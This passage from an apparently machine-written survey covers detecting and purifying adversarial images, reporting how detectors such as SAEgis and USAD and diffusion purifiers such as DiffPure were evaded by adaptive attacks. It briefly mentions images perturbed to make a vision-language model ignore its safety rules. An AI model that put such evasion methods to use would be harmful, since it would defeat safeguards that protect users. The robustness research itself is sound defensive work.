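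| Density of clean images with similar activity | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement when random units are off | Detects 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, with changes five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| A blurred copy of the image | Undoes 80% of the weaker attacks | Evaded, with no larger changes |

Some of the early successes came from quirks of MNIST. The pixels around the edge of its images are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. A detector based on minor patterns of variation mostly picked up changes to this black border, which CIFAR-10 photographs lack. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of attacked images had a higher density than their originals, which made them appear more normal.

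The hardest detector to evade ran the classifier 30 times with different random units switched off each time, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack left 60% of attacked images detectable, because the detector's score varied so widely that no value of c worked well. Judged by that attack alone, the detector would have looked fairly strong. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the score from the objective and attacked many fixed copies of the network at once, each with different units switched off. An image that fooled all the copies also gave consistent answers when new random units were switched off. On CIFAR-10, this attack needed a change with an L2 norm of only 1.1, about 5 of the 255 brightness levels if spread evenly, which they judged imperceptible.

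Keeping a detector's details secret added little protection. For the detector with an extra category, an attacker who knew only the detector's type trained a copy on separate data. Perturbations computed on the copy fooled the original 98% of the time.

Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks evade it with little visible distortion. One way to strengthen an attack is to raise κ, which widens the wrong category's lead. That category is then more likely to remain the top prediction after squeezing, so the predictions before and after squeezing are more likely to agree. In a separate paper, Carlini and Wagner also evaded MagNet with only slightly larger perturbations.

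### Rebuilding the image from its predicted category

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) makes the reconstruction depend on the classifier's output, which MagNet's autoencoder does not use. It uses a capsule network, in which each category has its own group of units, called a capsule. A capsule's activity represents both how likely the category is and what this example looks like, such as the slant of a digit. A decoder redraws the image from the predicted category's capsule alone. If an attack makes the network classify a 4 as a 9, the decoder draws something like a 9, and the difference from the input image is large.

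The researchers also ran a joint attack, which pushed the network towards a wrong category while keeping the reconstruction error low. The attack evaded the detector, but typically had to make the image look like the target category. In a follow-up paper, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) found that the attack's success depended on how similar the original and target categories looked.

If a person also sees a 9, the network's answer is arguably correct, so a defence that forces attackers to change the image this much would succeed even when it doesn't flag the image. The evidence for this claim comes from small, simple images, mainly digits and clothing, which decoders reconstruct well. Photographs vary far more within a category, and a vague reconstruction of a cat is not a precise test of whether an image fits that category. The visible changes also come from only one search, and a better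 attack might find images that keep the reconstruction error low and still look like the original to a person.

### Attacks that a detector has not seen

A detector can miss an attack even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. Carlini and Wagner found that the separate network that takes internal layer activations as input caught 99% of images from two simple attacks, but only 81% from their own stronger attack. A detector trained on examples of one attack may learn traces of that attack, such as a particular texture, that another attack may not leave.

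Training on more kinds of attack can help, but it does not stop someone who deliberately removes the traces. Good results on unfamiliar attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector will withstand an attacker who knows it. Two recent studies tested unfamiliar attacks thoroughly but did not run a detector-aware attack.

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute 51 statistics from an image's pixels, such as the share of fine detail and the directions of edges, and pass them to a small classifier. They used 6,000 images per attack, half of them clean. Accuracy was at least 97.8% when training and testing used the same attack, and ranged from 86.2% to 99.6% when the attacks differed. On images altered to make a vision-language model ignore its safety rules, accuracy was 86.8% with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The main results give accuracy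 on these balanced sets instead of a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

Yang and colleagues support their design with a proof that a flat boundary can separate an image from its attacked copy if the two differ enough in their statistics. But the proof uses a new boundary for each pair, whereas a detector needs one boundary that works for all images. The statistics are fairly simple functions of the pixels, so an attacker could add them to the attack's objective, using smooth approximations where necessary.

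*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for models that answer questions about images. A sparse autoencoder inside the model represents the model's activity with 32,768 features, only 64 of which can be active at a time. SAEgis finds the 256 features whose activity rises most in attacked images and raises an alarm if too many of them are active. The researchers set the threshold so that 2% of clean images would trigger a false alarm.

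The SAEgis experiments used three attacks on two sets of general images and one of medical images, with 100 clean and 100 attacked images in each test. The paper reports no perturbation budget. The version of SAEgis that combines three layers caught between 91% and 100% of attacked images when the attack and the type of image were familiar. When the attack was new, a one-layer version caught only 35% of attacked general images, while the three-layer version caught 99%.

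New types of image caused too many false alarms. When the threshold came from medical images and the test used general ones, SAEgis caught every image from one attack, but its precision was 81.9%. With 100 clean images in the test, this means about 22 false alarms instead of the intended 2. Precision would be even lower in use, where attacks are rare. The researchers also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a score, as MagNet does with pixels, but it was almost the same for clean and attacked images.

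### Detectors facing attackers who know them

A signature-guided verifier checks whether an image fits the category that the classifier has chosen. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start with a copy of the classifier and train it on attacked images, while the original stays fixed. When a new image arrives, the original gives its answer, and the verifier's score is

A(x) = 1 − p_verifier( predicted category | x )

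If the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9. Each category has its own threshold, set so that 5% of clean images should score above it. The measured false-alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

The attacks used in training aim at both networks. They also imitate the "signature" of the target category, a pattern of internal activity that separates real members of the category from attacked images. For comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four older types of detector, each through its own score. This table shows the share of successful attacks that went undetected with PGD and a budget of 8/255:

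| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, computed from all category scores | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Simple classifier of internal activity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Signature-guided verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The older scores were nearly useless against an informed attacker. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.55%, meaning that a random attacked image scored higher than a random clean one 0.55% of the time. This happened because the attack made its images look more normal than clean ones.

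The verifier did clearly better, but more than half of the attacks still passed. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Carlini and Wagner recommend for comparisons, it caught only 21.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Each attack also had to produce one particular wrong category, so attacks would probably succeed more often if any wrong answer counted. By that measure, the best adversarially trained network misclassifies about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, although it is a much larger model than the ResNet-18 used here.

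Most of the verifier's advantage comes from adversarial training. In matching tests on CIFAR-10, removing it raised the share of attacks that passed from 53.8% to 99.8%. This fits a theorem that detecting attacked images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but slightly weakened detection, since 51.1% of attacks passed in a version without them.

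The verifier's protection did not extend to attacks limited by L2 norm, the total length of the change to an image. With an L2 budget of 3.0, about 95% of attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but 38% did on STL-10. That budget is large for the small images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.7. STL-10 images are normally 96 pixels wide, so the same budget is spread over nine times as many values, which may explain the difference.

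The same researchers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), built a detector for models such as CLIP in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. It compares each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on. From the similarity scores it computes 43 numbers, which describe, for instance, whether related phrases give similar results and how the results change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small network then uses these numbers to separate clean from attacked images. Measuring stability under blurring and shifting, the idea behind feature squeezing, improved detection more than any other addition to the basic statistics.

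On ordinary PGD attacks against CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255), the detector caught 92.9% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and its AUC was 98.7%. Across three datasets, three models and five attacks, AUC ranged from 91.0% to just under 100% when the detector had trained on the same attack. When attacks targeted the detector, AUC averaged 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. The researchers do not report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate for these attacks.

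They conclude that the detector keeps much of its power against informed attackers, but their own results give reason to doubt the strength of the attack. Under the same protocol, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 74.1% against PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.55% in the verifier study. The two studies used different models and different versions of the distance, so the numbers need not match, but the gap is large enough that the attack on response profiles may have been weak. The paper also does not write out its joint objective. The test would be much more convincing if the attack first drove the Mahalanobis AUC close to zero on the same model.

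Detectors that read a classifier's internal activity may also stop working when the owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps most of the old detector and trains a small adapter to translate the new classifier's activity for it. Under four detector-aware attacks, this worked better on average than training a new detector, though not reliably when data was very scarce. The comparison supports reusing a detector, but it does not show how strong the original was.

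### Testing a batch of images together

Statistical tests look for signs of attack in a group of images instead of judging each one. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's internal features to compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. One statistic compares how spread out the two sets are. A set's spread is an image's similarity to itself, which is 1, minus the average similarity between different images in the set. If that average is 0.6 for the clean images and 0.3 for the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and the statistic is their squared difference, 0.09. For the other statistic, *USAD* adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the features respond.

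USAD combines the two statistics, then pools all the images and repeatedly divides them at random into two sets. It raises an alarm if the combined statistic is larger for the real division than for 95% of the random ones. A batch drawn from the same source as the clean reference set provably causes a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

The CIFAR-10 tests used an attack budget of 4/255, half the usual limit. USAD detected every batch of ten images attacked with ordinary PGD. When the attacker modified PGD to lower the combined statistic as well, USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of ten, 99.8% of batches of 20 and all larger batches. Detection with the spread statistic alone fell from 100% to 18.6% for batches of ten when the attacker targeted that statistic, so most of USAD's remaining strength seems to come from the response to noise or from combining the statistics.

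This is the best result against informed attackers among the recent detectors, but the task was easier. An alarm does not identify which images are altered, and every image in those batches was attacked. When Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images with ordinary PGD images in batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches with 20 attacked images and 35% of those with 10. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can hide one altered image among many clean ones, without knowing anything about the detector. The test can also raise an alarm when the images change for harmless reasons, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so fog in front of a camera could trigger it.

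## Attack experiments on image restoration by generative models

A detector can reject an attacked image but cannot recover the right answer. Purification tries to recover it by restoring the image with a generative model and giving the result to an ordinary classifier. The generative model usually learns only from clean images, so the designer need not know the attack in advance or retrain the classifier.

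PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both from 2018, were early purifiers. PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and shifts unlikely pixels towards more probable values. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers into a picture. Defense-GAN searches for the list whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture instead.

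PixelDefend changes images only slightly, which makes it an easy target for BPDA, where the attacker treats the defence as the identity function when computing gradients. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 95% on clean images and 9% under such an attack, with a budget of 8/255. Defense-GAN is vulnerable because a GAN can also generate images that the classifier gets wrong, and an attacker can steer the search towards one of them. Nie and colleagues tried the same kind of search with StyleGAN2, a stronger GAN, in front of a classifier that detects eyeglasses in portraits, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 10.8% under attack.

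### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

Nie and colleagues replaced the GAN with a diffusion model and called the method DiffPure. Like DDA, which restores images with natural corruption, DiffPure first mixes the incoming image xₐ with random noise z, giving √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t* rises from 0 to 1. It then runs the diffusion model backwards from level t* to level 0. At each step the model estimates the noise in the image, and DiffPure removes part of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the restored image. Because the noise is random, the same input gives a slightly different restored image each time.

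On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1, or 100 of the model's 1,000 noise levels. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90. A perturbation of 8 brightness levels shrinks to 7.6, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels, so the noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel. But the attacker chooses the direction of all 3,072 changes. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum with equal weights, the noise would typically shift it by 55 × 41, or about 2,300 units, while the perturbation could shift it by 3,072 × 7.6, or about 23,000. Adding noise is therefore not enough, and much of the protection must come from the reverse steps.

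As with DDA, more noise also hides more of the object. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *ADBM* with a fast five-step version of DiffPure. When they raised the number of noise levels from 100 to 150, accuracy under attack rose from 42.2% to 49.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.9%.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between an image restored by DiffPure and its clean original. Li and colleagues point out that this limit is always larger than the perturbation, so it does not guarantee that DiffPure removes any of the perturbation.

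### From 71% to 46%

In the original tests, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier scored 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. This was 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained network of the same type that used no extra data. Later evaluators attacked the same defence with better tools:

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
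| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Through a shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.60% | 66.06% |
| Lee and Kim | Through a shortened purifier | PGD with EOT | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Through the full purifier | PGD with EOT | – | 45.83% |

The main obstacle for an attacker is memory. Computing an exact gradient requires the intermediate results of all 100 reverse steps, and each step is a pass through a large network. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to avoid storing these results. It obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the restored image. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

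Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and tested the resulting perturbations on the full purifier. Under PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over several runs, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the shortened purifier's gradient. With the latter gradient, accuracy was 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with EOT, and Lee and Kim caution that AutoAttack may be a poor choice for randomised defences.

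Li and colleagues removed the remaining approximation by using gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. The gradient then covers all the steps that DiffPure takes. On the larger classifier, this lowered accuracy from 51.13% to 45.83%. The attack ran 200 PGD steps and averaged 20 gradients at each, which required 400,000 passes through the diffusion network per image. Doubling the number of averaged gradients gave 45.64% and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%, both within the variation between runs. More computation evidently would not have strengthened this attack, though a different kind of attack might find more errors.

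Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, show how much a test that uses less computation can overstate the defence's robustness. DiffPure scored 69.0% when the attacker took 20 PGD steps with one gradient per step, 56.0% with ten gradients per step, and 48.9% with 200 steps and 20 gradients per step. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that standard attacks fail against diffusion purifiers because of vanishing or exploding gradients, memory and randomness. Its attack also tries to disturb the images at intermediate steps of the purification.

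Better attacks also reversed other conclusions. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. One such classifier scored 69.0% alone and 58.2% with purification. They also tested steering the restoration to stay similar to the input, which can easily preserve the attack. Under BPDA, accuracy stayed near 75% with or without steering. When the attack used gradients through the purifier, accuracy was 38.4% without steering and 6.9% with the type of steering that best preserved clean accuracy.

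### Attacks that adversarial training did not prepare for

DiffPure scores about 46%, far below the 74.97% of the best adversarially trained network on the same dataset. Purification compares better when the attack is of a type that the network was not trained on. Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure and four networks trained at 8/255, using perturbations with other kinds of limit. Under a limit of 1 on the L2 norm, the networks scored between 28% and 32%, and DiffPure scored 60.8%. Under a limit of 12 on the sum of all changes, the networks scored between 8% and 12%, and DiffPure scored 44.3%.

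DiffPure also does well against attackers who don't know it is there. On the SVHN house-number dataset, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the system and one that transfers perturbations from the undefended classifier. DiffPure's accuracy averaged 92.2%, close to its clean accuracy of 93.9%, compared with an average of 81.4% for the best adversarially trained network. However, none of these attackers had their own purifier on which to develop attacks.

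### Restored images are farther from the originals

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards. Spread evenly across the image, these distances are about 5 and 17 brightness levels at every pixel. A standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, also fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Liu and Wei found that the distance increased with several attacks, with versions of the purifier that use less randomness, on ImageNet, and with random perturbations instead of attacks.

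Most of the movement comes from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei purified one image several times with different noise, the directions of the changes were weakly correlated (0.22). When they kept the noise the same and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. They estimated that the noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the small differences between inputs did.

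In the original DiffPure experiments, Nie and colleagues also tested a version with the same diffusion model but no fresh noise in the reverse steps. It scored 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the standard version, and they suggested that the lack of randomness made it easier to attack.

### Attacks with a known random seed

A computer generates random noise from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, a purifier always adds the same noise and becomes a fixed function, which PGD can attack without averaging. Liu and Wei used the same seed for the attack and the test, and accuracy at 8/255 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, a similar experiment with BPDA lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

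The 48-point drop overstates the effect of knowing the seed, because the 71.9% accuracy was measured under plain PGD. Accuracy was 59.3% with EOT in their tests, and Li and colleagues reduced it to 45.8% with an attack that required more computation. Relative to 45.8%, knowing the seed lowers accuracy by about 22 points, although the two studies used different diffusion and classifier networks.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment that separated the noise the purifier adds at the start from the noise it adds during the reverse steps. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, the standard purifier kept much of its robustness, but a version with no noise in the reverse steps lost almost all of it. The standard purifier's robustness collapsed only when the attacker also knew the noise from the reverse steps. Both versions should have been about equally robust if the starting noise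 simply masked the perturbation.

Liu and Wei explain the gap geometrically. Suppose that, for a given seed, one direction of change is especially harmful, and the classifier fails once the perturbation has moved the image far enough along it. An attack computed with another seed points in a different direction. If the correlation between the two directions is 0.17, a perturbation of length 1 moves the image by only 0.17 in the harmful direction, which is enough to defeat the classifier on an image that fails at 0.1 but not on one that fails at 0.3. Measured correlations were 0.08 between attacks computed with two different seeds and 0.17 between an EOT attack and the attack for the actual seed. Across several attacks, accuracy fell as this correlation rose. However, all the attacks computed without the seed had correlations below about 0.2, so the relationship is untested between there and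 1.

### Robustness through compression

With a known seed, 23.7% of images still survive, whereas an undefended classifier gets almost none right. Liu and Wei attribute this remainder to compression. They define the compression rate as

CR = ‖f(x₀ + η) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier with a fixed seed, x₀ is a clean image and η is a small random change. If two images are 1.0 apart before purification and 0.24 apart afterwards, the rate is 0.24. This fits with the growing distance from the original, because the purifier can move a clean image and its altered copies a long way while bringing them closer to one another.

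At a rate of 0.231, a budget of 8/255 shrinks to the equivalent of about 1.8/255 by the time the image reaches the classifier. Liu and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each purified clean image, and counted how many images could withstand the reduced budget. This gave a prediction for each type of purifier without attacking it:

| Purifier with fixed seed | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
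|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the start and in the reverse steps | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse process only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Noise at the start only | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the three purifiers correctly, and two of them are within about two points. The prediction for the second purifier is off by six points, possibly because the rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker can search for a direction in which the purifier compresses less.

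Restoration preserves changes to an image better in some directions than in others. In a simplified model where images follow a Gaussian distribution, one restoration step of size h multiplies a change in a given direction by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of images in that direction. With h = 0.5, a change in a direction with variance 1 shrinks by half, but one in a direction with variance 10 keeps 95% of its size. Liu and Wei observed the same pattern in real diffusion models, where the reverse steps suppress changes that are rare in natural images and mostly preserve common ones.

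Liu and Wei recommend designing purifiers directly for compression. Such a purifier should bring similar images close together and keep accuracy high on clean images. The accuracy condition is essential because a purifier that turned every image into the same grey square would compress perfectly but be useless. Liu and Wei did not build such a purifier, so their recommendation is still only a design goal.

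### Does randomness count as protection?

Whether 46% or 24% is the fairer figure for DiffPure depends on what an attacker can know. Liu and colleagues call the known-seed attack realistic if the attacker learns the seed or the starting state of the random number generator, which could happen if software ships with a fixed seed. But an operator can draw an unpredictable seed for every image, and under the usual definition, as given by Croce, Gowal and colleagues, a white-box attacker does not know the generator's state.

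The researchers draw different lessons from their experiments. Liu and Wei classify the extra robustness as gradient masking and call only the robustness that remains with a fixed seed "bona fide". Liu and colleagues treat randomness and purification as two separate sources of protection and want to strengthen both. In their preliminary test, adding more random steps to DiffPure raised its robustness but slightly lowered its accuracy on clean images.

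The term gradient masking only partly fits DiffPure. In the rounding defence, harmful perturbations exist but a weak attack fails to find them. DiffPure uses a fresh seed for every image, so a perturbation made for one seed is often harmless with the next. When Liu and Wei computed attacks with one seed and tested them with another, accuracy was 77.4%. The attacker needs a perturbation that works with most seeds, and fewer of those may exist. A perfect attack without the seed cannot do better than a perfect attack with it, so DiffPure's true robust accuracy against an attacker who lacks the seed probably lies between 77.4% and the accuracy measured when the attacker has the seed. Liu and Wei expect that averaging over many more runs would lower the measured accuracy. Li and colleagues saw no clear difference when they doubled the number of runs from 20 to 40, but that is a small increase.

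Randomness also helps an attacker who can try again. If a perturbation works with one seed in ten, submitting the same image 20 times has an 88% chance of producing at least one error. A system that acts on a single photograph is safer in this respect than an upload filter that accepts repeated attempts. Averaging the answers from many purification runs would make retrying less useful. Lee and Kim found that averaging raised clean accuracy by up to 8 points and left accuracy under attack about the same.

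### Training the purifier on attacked images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has never seen an attack. Li and colleagues continued the training of such a model so that it leads from a noisy attacked image to the clean original, and called the result an adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM). In training, they know both the clean image x₀ and the perturbation δ, so they can define a path between the two ends:

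xₜ = (noisy version of x₀ + δ at level t) − kₜ · δ

The weight kₜ is 0 at the highest noise level, where the whole perturbation is present, and 1 at level 0, where none remains. The model learns to predict the random noise plus a share of the perturbation, so each reverse step removes some of both. Li and colleagues computed the perturbations with three steps of PGD against a fixed classifier. The extra training took about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

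Under the full attack of 200 steps and 20 gradients, ADBM scored 47.7%, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure with the same fast five-step sampler. It also did better under the two other types of perturbation limit, by 5.3 and 2.5 points, but its clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower. With a single reverse step, which makes purification much faster, it still scored 45.7%. Li and colleagues prove that a one-step ADBM would restore the clean image perfectly if its training error fell to zero. That condition is hard to meet, and it covers only perturbations like those used in training, whereas an attacker computes new ones against the finished model.

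Liu and colleagues also trained on attacked images but first disguised the perturbations as noise. They drew random Gaussian numbers and replaced the largest value in the perturbation with the largest random number, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. This keeps the perturbation's pattern in a form that suits a diffusion model. The training raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.8% under the long attack. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew all the random values, so the training improved the purification itself rather than merely adding uncertainty.

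### Classifying with the diffusion model

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier. If it accepts a category as an extra input, it can estimate how likely the image is given each category, and Bayes' rule converts these estimates into a probability for each category. The system adds noise to the image, the model predicts that noise once for each category, and the system averages the prediction errors over many noise levels. If the average error is 0.10 with "frog" and 0.12 with "cat", the image fits "frog" better. To change the answer to "cat", an attacker has to make the image more likely as a cat than as a frog under a model of the entire image.

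Li and colleagues describe one such design, the robust diffusion classifier, which first adjusts the image to make it more likely under the model. It needs no separate classifier, but they say it takes several hundred times as much computation as ADBM. This was too much for their attack experiments, so they report no accuracy for it under the evaluation that lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 45.8%. It also can only classify images, whereas a purifier can clean the input to other systems, such as a model that answers questions about pictures. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, mention a 2025 design that needs less computation, in which a diffusion model turns the input into one of several easily distinguished pictures, each representing a label.

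### Purifiers from 2026

Dou and colleagues purify images with a model that hides some patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the visible ones. They found that small perturbations disturb the model's sense of which patches belong together, which makes the reconstruction worse. AMRM-Pure therefore changes the image in small steps that lower the reconstruction error:

x ← x − λ · sign ∇ₓL(x)

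L is the reconstruction error and λ the step size. The rule is PGD with the sign reversed, since it minimizes an error rather than maximizing one. Test-time training with masked autoencoders uses the same kind of reconstruction but adjusts the model instead of the image.

Dou and colleagues used 200 PGD steps with 20 gradients per step, on 512 images with five random seeds. The table compares their results with those of other purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the attacks used the same numbers of steps and gradients.

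| Purifier | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, tested by Li and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.5% | 45.8% |
| ADBM | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| DiffPure trained on disguised perturbations | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.9% | 55.8% |
| Eight rounds of purification, from Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.2% | 55.8% |
| AMRM-Pure | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.0% | 50.6% |
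| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned with a classification loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.1% | 62.1% |

Lee and Kim's design uses little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, then averages the results of ten runs. They used a shortened version of the design to compute their attack, so its score may be too high, as DiffPure's once was for the same reason.

AMRM-Pure has the best score, but that score may overstate its robustness. Dou and colleagues report 75.8% accuracy for the fine-tuned version, against 63.4% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, under AutoAttack, which they describe as too weak for diffusion-based defences. Under PGD with EOT the score is 62.1%, and the advantage disappears. The update rule also uses only the sign of a gradient. Tiny changes in the input do not change the sign, so computing the exact gradient through the update gives almost the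 same result as if the purifier left the image unchanged. An adaptive attack could replace the sign with a smooth function, which might reduce AMRM-Pure's accuracy further.

*NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise in diffusion-based purification, which brings back the trade-off between hiding the perturbation and preserving the object. *TARO* (2026) presents an optimisation method that uses a diffusion model as the purifier, and tests it with DiffBreak, an attack from 2025. DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes and limits them by visual similarity rather than by a maximum change per pixel. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a one-step purifier, while TARO's method remained substantially more robust.

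The DiffPure result is not comparable with the 45.8% at 8/255, since individual pixels may change by more. But it fits the compression theory well, because smooth changes in colour and shading are common in natural images and a diffusion model has learned to preserve them.

### One attack against many purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an operator gains safety by keeping the choice of purifier secret or by switching between several at random. They computed perturbations on a single purifier, a diffusion model with three reverse steps, and applied them unchanged to eight others: two simple filters, JPEG compression, DiffPure and four newer diffusion methods. The attack used PGD with 40 steps and five gradients per step, on 500 ImageNet-type pictures that every system had classified correctly. With a budget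 of 4/255, it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

All the systems shared one ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had full access to it, which is easier than attacking an unknown system. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared classifier does not guarantee success, because perturbations computed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. They also made small random changes to pictures and recorded where these still affected the output, to find out what the purifiers have in common. Filters, compression and diffusion models left similar regions sensitive, although stronger purifiers left fewer such regions.

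This result is hard to reconcile with the low correlations that Liu and Wei measured between attacks for different seeds, because a perturbation that barely carries over from one run of a purifier to the next should not carry over to a different purifier. However, Liu and Wei's seed-to-seed test used perturbations made for a single seed, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over several runs and computed gradients through the purifier, which favours perturbations that work regardless of the noise. The success of Wang and colleagues' attack suggests that such perturbations are fairly common for ImageNet-type pictures, and that keeping the seed or the purifier secret protects less than the correlations imply.

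Attacks transferred much less often between adversarially trained classifiers. When Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on one of four such networks and tested them on the other three, the attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average at the same budget.

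## Attack experiments on other corrections made at test time

Purifiers such as DiffPure restore an image with a generative model. A system can also adjust the image until some other measure of normality improves, adjust the network's internal activity, or combine many outputs that should not all fail together. Several such designs scored well in their inventors' own tests but lost most or all of their advantage when other researchers attacked them.

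### Nine defences attacked again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues chose nine published defences that compute a correction for each image, and devised an attack on each. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. "Model alone" means the same classifier without the correction.

| Correction | Reported | Re-measured | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
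| Stable neural differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control of activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raising the loss for all categories together | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raising confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Making altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Lowering a detector's score, one step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Lowering a detector's score, ten steps | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
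| Reversal by a self-supervised signal | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adding noise, then removing it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Five of the nine corrections ran on a model that was already robust. None of them made it more robust, and four lowered its accuracy under attack by 1.0 to 5.5 points. A one-point drop could be chance, but the true drops are probably larger, because all these accuracies are upper bounds and the bounds are probably looser for the corrected models, where effective attacks are harder to find. All nine corrections also slow the model down.

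Only the last row shows a large gain over the model alone. That purifier works much like DiffPure, and its inventors had attacked it with BPDA even though all its steps have usable gradients. Croce and colleagues used the real gradients, averaged over 200 runs, and halved its accuracy.

Raising confidence in the first answer cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one, so any measured gain must come from misleading the attack. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced the model's accuracy to 66.6% with or without the correction. Perturbations computed on the model without the correction reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

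A default setting in AutoAttack inflated several of the reported figures. AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or if the model already misclassifies the image. Some researchers ran AutoAttack on a robust model and then tested their corrected version on the resulting images, so most of their "attacked" images were clean.

### Closed-loop control of activations

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) treat a network's layers as stages of a process that can drift off course in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*. Before the network is deployed, they record each layer's activity on clean images and find its main patterns of variation. A function Eₜ then rebuilds the activity xₜ of layer t using only those patterns, which removes anything that does not fit them.

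For each new image, the system adds an offset uₜ to the activity of every layer. The offsets start at zero, and several steps of gradient descent adjust them all together to lower

Σₜ ( ‖Eₜ(xₜ) − xₜ‖² + uₜᵀ R uₜ )

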